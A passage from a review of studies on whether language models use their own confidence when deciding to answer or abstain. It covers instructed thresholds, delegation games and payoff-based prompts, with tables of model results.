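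Gemma's activity just before it answered in the first phase also predicted its later abstentions, with an AUROC of 0.75, even after the researchers accounted for both measures of confidence and all their controls. They don't know what this additional signal represents. It doesn't seem to be extra knowledge of errors, because the part of Gemma's activity that predicted correctness beyond the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance.

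### Telling the model what threshold to use

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a certain threshold, and varied that threshold from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the confidence measured in the first phase affected abstention about equally.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would be equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence matched the threshold. The researchers estimated where each model's balance point actually was:

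stated threshold at the balance point = shift + scale × confidence,

with both the threshold and confidence in percent. Exact obedience would mean a shift of 0 and a scale of 1.

| Model | Shift | Scale | Balance point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −97.6 | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.0 | 0.66 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | −8.5 | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | −52.3 | 1.49 | 67% |

DeepSeek came closest to following the instruction. GPT-4o was far too cautious. With a stated threshold of zero, it should always have answered, but at 54% confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Raising the threshold by 10 points improved GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1 point.

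Gemma's abstention depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so the chosen one was not an outlier. Choosing it this way made a threshold effect likely in the main experiment, but did not guarantee an effect of confidence. A tester who had tried only the original prompt would have concluded that Gemma could not adjust its abstention to the threshold.

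The researchers say the instructions changed the abstention policy and left the underlying confidence essentially unchanged. Their evidence is that confidence from the first phase still predicted abstention at every threshold. But they measured that confidence before giving any threshold, so the thresholds could not have affected it. Testing the claim would require measuring confidence again at each threshold, without using the decision to abstain.

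### Letting a teammate answer instead

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman adapted animal tests into two games. In one, the Delegate Game, the model has to work out the confidence threshold for answering instead of being told it. The model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It can then answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, and its goal is to maximize the team's right answers. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below 40%.

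Nearly all the models delegated more when their teammate was better, so the value of the alternative affected their decisions. But some rarely delegated even to a teammate that had got every question right. OpenAI's models were especially unlikely to delegate, which Ackerman thinks may come from their training after the initial text-prediction stage.

He then tested whether models delegated the questions they would have got wrong. He used two sets of questions, one on science and one on general facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. To rule out external cues, he controlled for topic, answer type, question length, the share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models whose probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

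With those controls, the correlation between a model's earlier accuracy and its decision to answer never exceeded 0.3 for any of the 17 models on any of the four sets. At 0.3, accuracy explains about 9% of the variation left after the controls. Few models had a significant correlation on all four sets, though newer models generally did better. When Ackerman replaced accuracy with the spread of a model's earlier probabilities, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models therefore used their uncertainty more consistently than they avoided errors, partly because their uncertainty only moderately predicted whether they were right.

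External cues often predicted delegation as well as these internal measures did, but models sometimes delegated more when a cue marked questions they were better at. Several, for example, delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough to make the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two of the sets.

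Ackerman also addressed the problem of competition between responses. In one version, some of the more successful models saw a question and chose only whether to answer or delegate. They gave the answer later, much as Hampton's monkeys accepted or declined a test before its images appeared. Delegation was still related to the models' earlier uncertainty, though less strongly. This makes it harder to explain the results by direct competition between delegating and the possible answers.

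He also tried a simpler game with no teammate, in which a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost one and passing earned nothing. Passing depended more than delegating did on the models' estimates of how hard people would find a question. The usual abstention test may therefore encourage a model to judge how hard a question looks.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer, and learns that the answer was wrong. A model that can work out its earlier answer should now give a different one. Because models sometimes change an answer for no obvious reason, Ackerman also ran a comparison in which he told them that their response had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often in the Second Chance Game, but at best only about half as much as they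 should have.

He checked whether they were choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these could explain. These models were not the best at delegating, so knowing which answer one would give may be a separate ability from judging whether it would be right. All the models in the two games came out between February 2024 and August 2025, so they too are older than today's best models.

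### Raising the penalty for an error

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the stakes and let them decide when to abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and the researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer up to 100 points. They also asked the models how confident they were in their answers, which the instructed-threshold experiment did not measure.

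They tested ten models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning, and Qwen3-Next with reasoning. Most are small or inexpensive versions, and the newest, Gemini 3 Flash, dates from December 2025. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), and school arithmetic.

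The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models kept answering almost every question. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is more than 99% likely.

The table gives results for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. The researchers divided each score by one plus the penalty so that scores at different penalties could be compared. With this scaling, a model that answers every question scores its accuracy minus the threshold, and one that always abstains scores zero.

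| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score if it had applied Chow's rule to its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

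These results help to show whether the negative scores in Kalai and colleagues' experiment came from overconfidence or from a failure to apply the penalties. GPT-5 mini would have recovered about 84% of its loss by applying the rule to its own stated confidence, so its main problem was how it decided when to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have recovered only 40%, because it stated high confidence in many wrong answers and even applying the rule perfectly could not have made up for that.

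GPT-5 nano is the clearest example of a model that estimates its confidence fairly well but uses it badly when deciding whether to answer. On GPQA Diamond, its stated confidence averaged 68% and was fairly well calibrated. At penalties of 10 or more, it should therefore have abstained on nearly every question under Chow's rule, but its decisions matched the rule only 0.5% of the time.

On school arithmetic, by contrast, GPT-5 nano would have scored slightly lower if it had applied the rule. It got nearly all the problems right but stated an average confidence of only 81%. When a model's decisions disagree with its stated confidence, the stated confidence may be wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions may follow an internal estimate that is better than the one it states.

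The prompt may have contributed to the result, since it asked for "your best answer" straight after giving the scores. The researchers tried a second prompt that told models to abstain if they were not confident enough. The results changed very little, so it is unlikely that the models' behavior is explained entirely by their misunderstanding whether they could abstain.

### Announcing a reward for "I don't know"

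Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that announced payoffs could change abstention, though not in the way Chow's rule prescribes. They tested GPT-5 mini, which Wang and colleagues had also tested, on 14,267 factual questions from PopQA. (One appendix gives GPT-5.5's identifier for this model, so the two studies may not have tested the same one.) Each prompt stated the payoffs in points and asked the model to report its confidence. If the model responded "I don't know", it also had to give its best guess, so the researchers could check whether the answer it withheld was right or wrong.

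A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The prompt in the first row below did not mention points for abstaining, and the threshold in that row assumes that abstaining earned zero.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer only if *p* is above | Coverage | Errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 0.50 | 84.8% | 24.8% | 96.4% |
| +0.2 | 0.60 | 68.8% | 48.7% | 90.7% |
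| +0.4 | 0.70 | 68.9% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +0.6 | 0.80 | 68.2% | 48.7% | 89.4% |
| +0.8 | 0.90 | 64.8% | 53.6% | 88.1% |

Mentioning a reward for abstaining nearly doubled the share of wrong answers that the model withheld. The model still gave about nine in ten of its right answers, so its abstentions were selective. But raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered the share of questions it answered by only 4 percentage points. The model seems to have responded mainly to the presence of a reward rather than its size.

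At extreme payoffs, the reward for abstaining also had more effect than the penalty for a wrong answer. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 barely changed the results, although the confidence needed to justify answering rose from 70% to more than 99%. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' findings. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer still earned 1, the model should never have answered. It abstained much more, withholding 78% of its errors, but it still gave 68% of its right answers.

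The model also behaved differently under payoffs that had the same threshold. With no penalty for errors and a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, the threshold is 0.8, and the model answered 73.7% of the questions. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.6 for abstaining, the threshold is again 0.8, but the model answered 68.2%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 made little difference, which is sensible because it leaves the threshold unchanged.

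Zong and colleagues next added five general principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. At a reward of 0.4, coverage fell from 68.9% to 56.4%, a bigger drop than any change in the reward between 0.2 and 0.8 had produced. The principles did not specify the value of an error or an abstention. An increase in abstention after a change in stakes is therefore weak evidence that a model has calculated anything, since an encouraging tone may have much the same effect.

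When the researchers removed the request to state confidence from the full prompt, coverage fell to 25% and the model withheld many more right answers. Stating its confidence may help the model tell which questions to decline, but the difference could also arise because the request makes the prompt longer and more detailed.

Other differences between the two experiments could also explain why one produced more abstention. In *I-CALM*, the model could respond "I don't know" and still give its guess, so abstaining did not require it to withhold anything. That experiment also used short factual questions instead of difficult exam problems, and its prompt invited the model to admit ignorance. Both experiments only described the payoffs in words. The models lost nothing when they were wrong and could not learn from the result, whereas a macaque that makes an error sits through a timeout.

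GPT-5 mini may have a usable estimate of its error risk but be unable to work out a confidence threshold from a penalty. To test this, researchers could give one model the same questions with three different prompts. The first would tell it to answer only if it was more than 90% sure, the second would announce a penalty of 9 points for errors, and the third would announce no penalty and 0.9 points for abstaining. The best policy is the same in all three. If the model followed the percentage but did not respond to the penalty, the problem would be in working out the threshold. If it did not respond to any of the three, it would either lack a useful estimate of its confidence or fail to act on the one it had. Measuring its confidence separately, as Wang and colleagues did, would help show which.
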